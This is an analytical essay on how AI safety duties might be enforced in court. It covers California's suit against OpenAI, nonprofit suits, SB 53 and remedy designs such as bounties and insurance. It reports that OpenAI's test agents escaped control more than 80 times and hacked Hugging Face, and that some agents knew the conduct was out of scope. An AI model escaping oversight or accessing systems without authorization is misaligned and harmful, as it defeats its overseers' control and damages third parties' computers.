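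The state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its own internal policies. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out.

Two of the allegations come from the investigation itself. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI otherwise answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. Even with poor answers, the subpoenas produced a number that no outsider could have demanded before suing, because SB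 53 keeps incident reports secret. A state that gets too little can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, or it can sue, as Bonta did, and seek the documents as evidence.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer faces, according to Stanciuc. There is some support for this. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of agents misbehaving, and Anthropic was also investigating incidents. But a company cannot usually escape liability by pointing out that the state has not sued its competitors.

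### What the state can collect

The first of the state's two claims uses the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A practice is fraudulent in this sense if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not need to show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost money.

The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but the statute does not define a violation, and judges have counted them differently. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld a $6.8 million penalty against the online retailer Overstock, where the trial judge had counted each day as a violation. In 2022 another upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson over misleading material about pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each item the company had circulated. The table shows how much the method of counting would matter for OpenAI. The figure of about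 700 agents comes from LASST's complaint, and the last row assumes that a million Californians saw a misleading statement.

| What the judge counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 |
| Days of misleading statements, over a year | 365 | $912,500 |
| Agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Californians who saw a misleading statement | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

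The judge can award less than the maximum, and has to consider how serious and deliberate the violations were, how long they lasted, and how rich the defendant is. The state also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the violations, though any profit from a failed test would be hard to calculate.

The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a whole community, such as blocking a road or fouling the air. A judge orders the defendant to remove the danger or pay for its removal, so the cost depends on the size of the problem, not the number of violations. In the best-known California example, local governments sued three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. The trial judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a cleanup fund. An appeals court cut back the order in 2017, and the companies settled for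 $305 million in 2019. But in 2021 a California judge rejected a similar case against opioid manufacturers after a trial.

An order against OpenAI might require outside monitoring of its tests, or independent approval before it resumes some of them. The 80 losses of control matter because a judge will not order a company to remove a danger that has ended. Florida's attorney general sought a similar order on September 28, asking for a temporary ban on OpenAI developing models without independent oversight.

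A judge will decide the unfair competition claim without a jury. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that judges alone try such cases, even when the state seeks penalties. This removes OpenAI's risk of facing an angry jury and the state's need to explain AI testing to jurors.

### Why the state did not rely on SB 53

The complaint's cover page does not cite SB 53. Bonta has not publicly explained the choice in detail, but the two laws suggest several reasons.

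SB 53 covers too little of what happened. It imposes no duty of care, so a badly designed test does not in itself breach it, and most of the 80 incidents probably fall outside its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Its requirement that developers follow their own safety frameworks might apply, but the state would first have to show what OpenAI's framework promised about internal tests. SB 53 also has an exception for misleading statements made in good faith, which the Unfair Competition Law lacks.

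SB 53's remedies are also weaker than those of the Unfair Competition Law. Its penalty clause does not mention injunctions, which the older law allows. The state could also exceed SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation by proving more than 400 violations of the older law.

The older laws are also safer. The federal government has threatened to challenge state laws aimed at AI, but a general consumer statute and a nuisance doctrine that predates the United States are much harder to attack as AI regulation.

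The state could still add a separate claim for SB 53 penalties, or argue that a breach of SB 53 was one of the "unlawful" practices in the claim it has already brought.

### The nonprofits' suits

LASST was the first to sue OpenAI, on September 29. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the case appears to be the first public one seeking to hold a developer liable for harm done by its rogue AI. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting, which he attributed to "structural reasons". OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

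LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking law and thereby engaged in an unlawful business practice. It wants an order forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access other people's computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. It does not ask for damages.

The main dispute will probably be over the word "knowingly". Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face until Hugging Face got in touch. LASST argues that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It points out that OpenAI found a security breach in its test system, took the affected part offline on July 5 and resumed testing two days later, a few days before the attack. It also quotes a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that some agents had recognized that their conduct was "out of scope and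 unethical". The law treats an employee's knowledge as the employer's, but no court appears to have treated a model's reasoning as its developer's knowledge. AB 316 may not settle the point, because it does not say that a developer knows whatever its AI is doing.

The word "knowingly" also limits the order LASST wants. If OpenAI's staff were unaware of the next escape too, the company could argue that it had not knowingly accessed anything. Whitmer told Lotz that he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. The second part of the request, a ban on unfair practices that threaten serious public harm, would do more to achieve that. But it is vaguer, and a judge may hesitate to issue an order that does not specify what the company must do.

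The November 12 suit is far more ambitious. It aims to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing advanced AI systems, according to the full title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, a consumer group funded by donations.

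The nonprofits argue that the companies are building something they cannot control and know to be dangerous. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. The complaint from Platkin LLP quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It then lists incidents, including an attempt to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, as proof that the harm has begun.

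The nonprofits can use the defendants' own words, so they don't have to prove the danger from scratch. But a warning about the future is not an admission that today's business practice is unfair. California courts have never settled on one test of unfairness in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm against the usefulness of the practice, which here would mean weighing a possible catastrophe against all of AI's benefits to its users. Others require a link to a policy the legislature has already declared. The companies can point out that the governor vetoed SB 1047, which included a duty of care, and signed SB 53, which does not.

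California judges can also decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would draw them into complex economic policy that belongs to legislators or agencies. That is a clear risk for a request to halt frontier AI development, but less so for LASST's request to stop one company from breaking into computers.

As of early December, no judge appears to have ruled on whether any of the three California suits can go ahead. A defendant normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the papers, so formal answers to the two November suits were barely due by then.

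### Proposition 64 and the need for a loss

Until 2004 anyone could sue on behalf of the public under the Unfair Competition Law, even if they had not been injured. Proposition 64, which voters approved after suits against nail salons and car dealers, limits private suits to people who have suffered an actual injury and "lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition". Public prosecutors do not have to show such a loss.

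The loss needed to sue can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that people who had bought locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." could sue because they would not otherwise have bought them, even though the locks worked.

Advocacy groups rarely buy anything from the companies they sue, so to show they lost money they rely on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association objected to how the insurer Aetna treated doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours advising members and responding to the policy. The California Supreme Court held that diverting paid staff in this way can count as losing money if the group has a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, the practice threatens that mission, and the spending is separate from the cost of suing.

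LASST has built its case on this decision. In its complaint, which Bot Mutiny quotes, LASST says its staff spent "dozens of hours" explaining the attack to officials, advocacy groups and the public in three briefings, time they would otherwise have given to other projects. The number of hours is probably not a problem after *Kwikset*. OpenAI has a better argument on the other conditions. LASST exists largely to bring and support legal action over dangerous technology, and it sued about a month after OpenAI and METR published their reports on the incident. OpenAI could argue the briefings were LASST's normal work, or preparation for the suit.

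The four nonprofits also have to show a loss and connect it to the practice they want stopped. They can easily trace time spent responding to one break-in to one company, but it is harder to connect time spent worrying about advanced AI in general to any of the five.

All this depends on staying in state court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a group cannot "spend its way into standing" by opposing something it dislikes. A federal judge would probably find that LASST has no injury and send the case back to state court.

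A second advantage of state court is that plaintiffs can seek evidence sooner than investors in a securities case can. Under California's ordinary rules, they can request documents ten days after serving the complaint, unless the judge orders a delay. LASST might therefore see some of OpenAI's internal records even if it loses the case.

### Who pays the nonprofits' lawyers

Private plaintiffs who sue under the Unfair Competition Law cannot collect damages or penalties. They can recover money the defendant took from them, but OpenAI took nothing from LASST. In the filing condition, s × R is therefore zero, and only F, the court-ordered fees, can pay for the case.

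The Unfair Competition Law has no fee clause, so attorney's fees come from section 1021.5 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, a general law that also supports Proposition 65 plaintiffs. A court may award fees to a winning party whose case enforces an important right, significantly benefits the public, and costs more than the party's own stake would justify. A nonprofit that asks only for an injunction easily meets the last requirement because it has no money to gain.

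Section 1021.5 is more generous than the federal rules, partly because state judges can multiply the fee to reflect the risk of losing. The California Supreme Court allowed this in *Ketchum v. Moses* (2001), where it declined to follow *Dague*. The multiplier is often up to two and sometimes up to four. If a nonprofit spends $1 million on a case and the same work is worth $2 million at market rates, a multiplier of two would bring the fee to $4 million.

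| Fee multiplier | Award for a win | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | 50% |
| Two | $4 million | 25% |
| Four | $8 million | 12.5% |

LASST's suit could plausibly meet one of these thresholds, but the suit to stop frontier development probably cannot. If that suit has a 2% chance of winning, it would need a multiplier of 25.

Plaintiffs can also collect fees without a judgment. In *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004), a carmaker offered refunds to buyers of mislabeled trucks after they sued. The California Supreme Court allowed a fee award if the suit had merit, it caused the company to change, and the plaintiffs had tried to settle before filing. This rule could matter a lot in AI cases, because companies changed their chatbots soon after families sued. OpenAI says it has already taken a series of actions in response to the attack. To collect fees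 under this rule, LASST would have to show that its suit prompted some of those actions, even though regulators and reporters were also pressing for them.

The attorney general's suit is another obstacle to fees. Section 1021.5 allows them only if private enforcement was necessary. California courts have awarded fees to private groups that sued alongside a public prosecutor, but only when the groups contributed something the prosecutor did not. If Bonta wins a strong injunction against OpenAI first, LASST may have little left to win.

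The plaintiffs in the five-company case do not appear to have disclosed who is paying for it. They are represented by Platkin LLP, the private firm Gerstein Harrow, and LASST itself. Matthew Platkin, who runs Platkin LLP, was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026. Gerstein Harrow and LASST are also behind the September suit. Gardner found a similar pattern under the Clean Water Act, where a few experienced organizations bring most of the cases. The two private firms need paying clients or a fee award. LASST can rely on donors, as many environmental groups do, and donors may be satisfied with publicity, documents or a useful precedent.

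### Could private plaintiffs enforce SB 53 this way?

LASST's suit depends on the Unfair Competition Law's ban on any "unlawful" business practice. The ban lets a plaintiff base a claim on the breach of almost any other statute, which lawyers call borrowing. LASST is borrowing an anti-hacking law that lets only the owners of computers and data sue. Borrowing could also affect SB 53.

The California Supreme Court has allowed plaintiffs to use the state's Unfair Competition Law to sue over violations of statutes that gave them no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), it let a private group sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, a crime that only prosecutors could charge. The court went further in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). Congress had repealed customers' right to sue banks that broke its rules on disclosing account terms, but the court let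 customers sue over the same breaches under the Unfair Competition Law. It reasoned that they were enforcing California's law, not the federal one.

The exception is when the legislature has actually barred private suits. On the same day as *Rose*, the court confirmed in *Zhang v. Superior Court* that people cannot borrow the state's code of unfair insurance practices, because an earlier decision had barred private suits under it. They can still sue an insurer if the same conduct breaks another law.

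The question is whether SB 53 forbids private suits or merely fails to mention them. Developers would point to the clause under which only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. They would add that the legislature gave employees their own right to sue over retaliation, and would have done the same for others if it had wanted to. Plaintiffs would reply that the clause concerns only the penalty, which they are not asking for, and that SB 53 preserves duties and remedies under other laws. They could also note that California's main privacy statute expressly bars anyone from using it as the basis for a private suit under any other law, while SB 53 does not. The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument under existing decisions, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

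If they are right, SB 53 is open to more enforcers than its text suggests. District attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. San Francisco's city attorney used that law in 2024 against websites that make fake nude images with AI. New York offers less room because the RAISE Act expressly rules out a private right of action, and the state's consumer law lets private plaintiffs sue only over deception.

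The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI show how borrowing might work. The group concluded that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required, but it could not sue under SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it could claim that it had diverted staff from other work to investigate, and ask a judge to order OpenAI to follow the framework. It would need OpenAI's test results to prove the case, but could request them soon after filing. The later complaint, about reports that did not place models in the promised risk tiers, would be easier to prove because the reports are public.

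OpenAI could respond to the second suit by publishing the tiers, which would leave the judge with nothing to order. The Midas Project might still recover its legal fees under the *Graham* rule if it had asked OpenAI to correct the reports before suing and OpenAI had refused.

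## Which AI safety duties would be enforced, and by whom

Private suits have been common where proof of the breach was cheap to get, the award was large enough to pay for the case, and a court would hear the plaintiff. Cheap proof raises p and lowers C in the filing condition, and a larger award raises s × R or F. If no court will hear the plaintiff, p is zero, so the size of the award makes no difference.

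| Type of case | Cheap proof? | Large enough award? | Plaintiff a court will hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act | Yes, from public monitoring reports | Only for groups with low costs | Yes, people who use the river, while violations continue |
| Proposition 65 | Yes, from a laboratory test | Yes, mostly through fees | Yes, anyone suing in the public interest |
| False Claims Act | For insiders | If the fraud is large | Yes, on the government's claim |
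| SEC rewards | For insiders | If sanctions exceed $1 million | Not needed, since the agency sues |
| Securities class actions | Often not | If the share price fell | Yes, investors with a loss |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | Yes, a missing consent form | Yes, at least $1,000 a person | Yes, in state court |
| PAGA | Usually, from payroll records | Yes, through fees | Yes, workers who suffered the violation |
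| Chatbot deaths | Yes for the conversation, less so for fault | Yes | Yes, the family |
| SB 53 | Only for missing or contradictory documents | No, except fees for employees | Only employees, unless courts allow borrowing |

Past changes in these laws give a rough test of each condition. Clean Water Act suits became regular once courts accepted companies' own monitoring reports as proof. Suits under the Illinois biometric law rose sharply when the state's highest court let people sue without showing harm, and fell after the legislature lowered the maximum awards. Other things changed in those years too, but in Texas, where only the state could sue, a similar law went unused for 13 years, which also suggests that these conditions matter.

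A large award can make a suit worth bringing despite weak proof, but only if there is a plaintiff to bring it. For example, a relator with a 10% chance of winning still has reason to sue over a $10 million overcharge.

### The six duties

The table applies the three conditions to the duties of a frontier developer.

| Duty | Likely private enforcer now | Enforcer if the law added a private right of action | Weakest condition |
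|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Perhaps an advocacy group, by borrowing SB 53 | Advocacy groups and a few law firms | Plaintiff |
| Adherence | Perhaps an advocacy group, for promises it can check | The same groups, and insiders if they get a share | Proof |
| Truthfulness | Investors, and subscribers who paid because of the claim | Users in a class action | Proof |
| Reporting | Nobody | Insiders, if they get a share | Proof |
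| Care | Injured people and their families | The same people, and advocacy groups before any injury | Plaintiff before an injury, proof after it |
| Non-retaliation | The punished employee | The same, and contractors if the law covers them | Award |

Anyone can see when a developer has not published a required report, and fee awards could pay for such simple cases. But a missing report injures nobody in particular. For now, a group that wanted to sue would have to show that it lost money and persuade a California court to let it base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a violation of SB 53.

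Outsiders can check whether a company published a risk tier as promised, but not whether it ran a test it promised to run in private. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into whether AI companies were keeping their own safety commitments. A private right of action would not change that. It would mostly produce suits over the promises that are easiest to check, which may not be the ones that prevent disasters.

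**Truthfulness.** A company's statement is public, but the evidence that it was false is usually inside the company. Investors have the most money at stake if the truth moves the share price. Subscribers may also be able to sue under existing California law, as the lock buyers in *Kwikset* did. They could get their money back, but the award would be small unless many of them joined one case.

**Reporting.** SB 53 keeps incident reports secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether one is missing. Contractors might know, but legislators removed them from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the federal bill could also leave out evaluators whom developers hire to test their models, and employees who report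 breaches of state AI law.

**Care.** A family with a saved conversation meets all three conditions reasonably well. Before anyone is hurt, there is usually no plaintiff. A general right to sue over careless research would allow suits at that stage, but they would be expensive and hard to win because the court would have to judge the developer's whole safety program without an accident to focus on.

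An employee who suffers retaliation has a clear injury, and SB 53 shifts much of the burden of proof to the company. Winning can restore the employee's job or lost wages, but it may not repair their career in a small industry.

### How well this fits the AI cases so far

These conditions imply that private parties will sue over missing documents and false statements, and that injured users will sue over carelessly made products. Enforcement of adherence, reporting and care inside the laboratory will probably depend on insiders or the state.

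The chatbot cases fit best, and the San Francisco group alone had 33 of them by December 2026. Reporting fits too, since the public learned that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times only because a state attorney general subpoenaed the company.

The prediction about truthfulness has so far been half right. Several suits accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, but states brought the ones that rest mainly on that accusation. No investor appears to have sued a frontier developer over its safety testing. OpenAI was still private and Anthropic had only just launched its offering, so this may change. Nobody appears to have sued over a missing transparency report either. The Midas Project had alleged gaps and the borrowing argument was available, but inexpensive proof was not enough without a clear right to sue.

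The biggest gap in private enforcement concerns care inside the laboratory. Hugging Face had the best claim over the break-in it suffered, but the private suit that followed came from LASST, a nonprofit that can rely on donors and had no prospect of damages. Donors may pay for prominent cases like this one, but they are unlikely to hear about a skipped test that had no visible consequences.

### One skipped test under five designs

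Suppose a developer's framework requires a test for dangerous hacking skills. The developer releases a model without running the test, and nobody is hurt. The example rests on these assumptions:

- A suit normally costs $400,000, and a winner recovers the same amount in fees.
- An outsider with only a suspicion has a 20% chance of success. Someone with the test logs has an 80% chance.
- The penalty is $1 million, and the judge imposes all of it.
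- In the fixed-sum design, the law gives $100 to each of one million users. Their lawyers keep a quarter of the total and get no separate fee award. The case costs $2 million, because the developer will fight a $100 million claim harder.
- In the bounty design, the state pays for the case and pays the informant at least $5 million if it wins. The informant is a researcher with $3 million in unvested stock and a 50% chance of being identified and losing it, so the expected cost is $1.5 million. The chance of success includes the chance that the state takes up the tip.

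| Design | Payment for a successful case | Average result at 20% | Average result at 80% | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State enforcement only | None | No private case | No private case | None is enough |
| Fees only | $400,000 | –$320,000 | –$80,000 | 100% |
| Fees and a quarter of the penalty | $650,000 | –$270,000 | +$120,000 | 62% |
| Fixed sum per user | $25 million | +$3 million | +$18 million | 8% |
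| Bounty with a floor | $5 million | –$500,000 | +$2.5 million | 30% |

Under state enforcement, a case depends on whether the attorney general learns of the missing test and has time to pursue it. Fees alone wouldn't make the case profitable for an ordinary law firm. A nonprofit that could bring it for $200,000 would make $120,000 on average if it had the logs, but would lose $120,000 on average if it didn't.

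If the plaintiff receives a quarter of the penalty, suing is worthwhile only for someone who has the logs. A researcher who has them gets nothing under that design unless they are also the plaintiff. The main advantage of a qui tam clause is that it pays the person with the evidence.

The fixed sum is the only design that makes it financially worthwhile to sue on suspicion, which is also its main fault. A developer with a 20% chance of losing $100 million might pay up to $20 million to settle, even if it had run the test and merely kept poor records. It can also fail completely, since a class waiver in the terms of service would block most users from suing as a class, and a federal court would probably find that they had no injury.

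The bounty discourages tips based only on suspicion, because a researcher without evidence would be risking $1.5 million for little expected gain. If the state pursued only half of the well-documented tips, the chance of success would fall to 40%, but a researcher who submitted one would still come out $500,000 ahead on average. Without the floor on the bounty, a 30% share of the penalty would be $300,000, which would not cover the expected loss even if success were certain.

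### Design choices that change the result

Publishing more records would do the most to help private plaintiffs enforce the adherence duty, because it raises p and lowers C. If developers had to publish something like a Clean Water Act monitoring report, a skipped test would show up as a gap, and a nonprofit could sue even if it would recover only its legal fees. An independent audit could serve the same purpose if its findings were public. Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026, SB 315, that requires such audits of large developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. More records would lead to some trivial suits over late or misdated entries, but the greater risk is that developers would promise fewer tests, which would leave too few serious suits.

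Penalties tied to revenue would fix the weak deterrent under SB 53, but they can make even very weak claims worth filing. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, a 1% penalty is $200 million. A plaintiff who spent $2 million on the case and stood to receive a quarter of the penalty would need only about a 4% chance of winning to break even. Cutting the plaintiff's share to 1% would raise that to 50%, assuming a winning plaintiff also recovers its $2 million in fees, and the developer would still face the full $200 million penalty. Judges would have to check settlements closely, because the parties could relabel penalty money as fees, as they do under Proposition 65.

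A minimum reward mainly affects insiders. It could attract weak tips, but Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. If false accusations regularly led to fines, companies would expect to pay whether or not they followed the rules, and would have less reason to follow them. An office with enough staff to reject bad tips avoids this. Beri and Baker also say a reward should stay below the sanction, to prevent staged violations. A $5 million minimum would therefore need a penalty well above SB 53's $1 million. They also see a political risk that companies might cite a very generous reward program as a reason to resist mandatory audits.

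Giving developers notice and time to fix a breach works well for minor paperwork, such as a late annual update. If they could also avoid all penalties by belatedly completing a report or test that was due by a model's release, they could wait to be caught, as polluters can after *Gwaltney*, and there might be too few serious suits. A law could waive the penalty for late updates once they are filed, but only reduce it for missing reports and skipped tests, as California now does for employers that correct wage violations. It could also make the developer repay the cost of finding the breach.

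Letting an agency take over or dismiss suits is the best protection against trivial ones, since an official can decide that a harmless breach is not worth a court's time. But an official who is overworked or friendly to the industry might also block serious suits. Having several officials can reduce that risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would let state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports and referrals, so another office might pursue a case that one office ignored.

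Caps on repeat plaintiffs address a problem that frontier AI law is unlikely to have. Goldberg and Hansen describe a woman who filed more than 600 suits in five years over disability information on the websites of hotels where she did not plan to stay. They also count 2,788 suits in 2024 under a federal law on unwanted calls and texts, which allows up to $1,500 per call or text. Both laws cover a vast number of businesses, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so nobody could file 600 suits against them. Experienced plaintiffs have also won more often under the Clean Water Act and recovered more under the False Claims Act, so a cap would risk losing serious cases for little benefit. A cap makes more sense for rules that cover thousands of chatbot apps.

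### What legislators and advocates have proposed

Most American proposals from 2025 and 2026 leave enforcement of safety duties to officials and auditors, and let private plaintiffs sue only after someone is hurt. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has worked on both public and private enforcement. In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would require independent audits of the largest developers. Violations could cost $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could seek injunctions.

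The two representatives introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks and hire an independent auditor to check compliance every year. It would also count any loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, whether or not anyone was hurt, which closes a gap in SB 53. But *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* found that auditors exposed fewer frauds than employees did, and according to the Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), the bill dropped the draft's whistleblower protections and gives the federal office no power to demand documents. Enforcement under the bill would therefore probably bring too few serious cases.

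The FRONTIER Act would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but leave general laws in place. That would probably end the attempt to enforce SB 53 by borrowing it. LASST's suit, which borrows an anti-hacking law, would have a better chance of surviving.

In October Trahan proposed a separate liability bill, the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That could help victims like Hugging Face, though the difficulty of winning was not its only reason for not suing. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would go further and make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents in both civil and criminal law (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable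 for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The AI LEAD Act would create federal claims for design defects and failure to warn (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*), which would help families who now have to argue about whether a chatbot is a product. All three bills address harm that has already happened, so they carry little risk of trivial suits but would do nothing about a skipped test that has not caused harm.

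The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, drafted a model state bill that allows private suits only after a catastrophe. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers would be strictly liable for harm above that threshold. The bill would allow class actions and forbid forced arbitration, removing several of the barriers that have stopped other plaintiffs. The institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when only the laboratories have access to the evidence. But no one could sue under the bill over a near miss such as the July break-in, and after a catastrophe the developer might not be able to pay. Weil's proposal for punitive damages would instead collect the money while accidents were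 still small.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed a plan closer to the Illinois biometric law. It would let people sue companies that trained AI on their personal data without explicit consent and collect statutory and punitive damages and legal fees, according to CFO Dive. With millions of people in a training set, even a small sum for each would add up to enormous claims. The plan risks too many trivial suits unless federal courts dismiss most of them for lack of injury.

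An Illinois bill would reduce private enforcement. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill would encourage publication without anyone needing to sue over a missing report, because a developer that failed to publish one would lose the protection. But a thin report might be enough to qualify, and victims of a protected developer's carelessness could not sue for breach of a duty of care.

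Neither the federal bills nor the Future of Life Institute's model bill appears to have become law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The new Congress that meets in January 2027 may be more receptive to such bills.

### Fine-insured bounties

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a system for crime in general that relies almost entirely on private enforcement. The law sets a fine for each offense and a bounty for whoever proves it. Everyone must carry insurance that will pay any fine, so fines are paid even when the offender can't afford them. Insurers and their clients negotiate the terms, which may include inspections or limits on what the client can do.

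Suppose the fine for skipping a required test were $100 million. An insurer that saw a 5% chance each year of having to pay it would charge at least $5 million a year. If inspecting the test logs before each release cost $500,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%, the insurer's expected payout would fall by $4 million a year. Insisting on inspections would therefore save the insurer $3.5 million a year, and it would in effect become the developer's safety inspector.

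Fine-insured bounties address some objections to paying enforcers from penalties. The fine can be large enough to deter the developer while the bounty stays small enough to limit wasteful searching, much as Polinsky suggested. Polinsky also pointed out that enforcers paid this way earn nothing once everyone obeys the rules. An insurer would still earn premiums, so it would have reason to keep inspecting, though less if bounty hunters gave up and violations became less likely to be caught.

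A developer facing a $100 million fine could still bribe a researcher with far more than the $5 million bounty to keep quiet. The law could offer a second bounty for reporting the bribe, but someone would have to find out about it.

Hanson's system carries the highest risk of trivial cases of any design here. No official could overlook a harmless breach, so the rules would have to define each offense precisely. That is possible for a missing report or a skipped test, but "reasonable care" is too vague, and nobody can write a rule against a danger that researchers have not yet discovered. Insurers would also have very little history to price the risk with. In California, the legislature would have to change the law first, because the state forbids insurance from covering penalties in unfair competition suits brought by public prosecutors.
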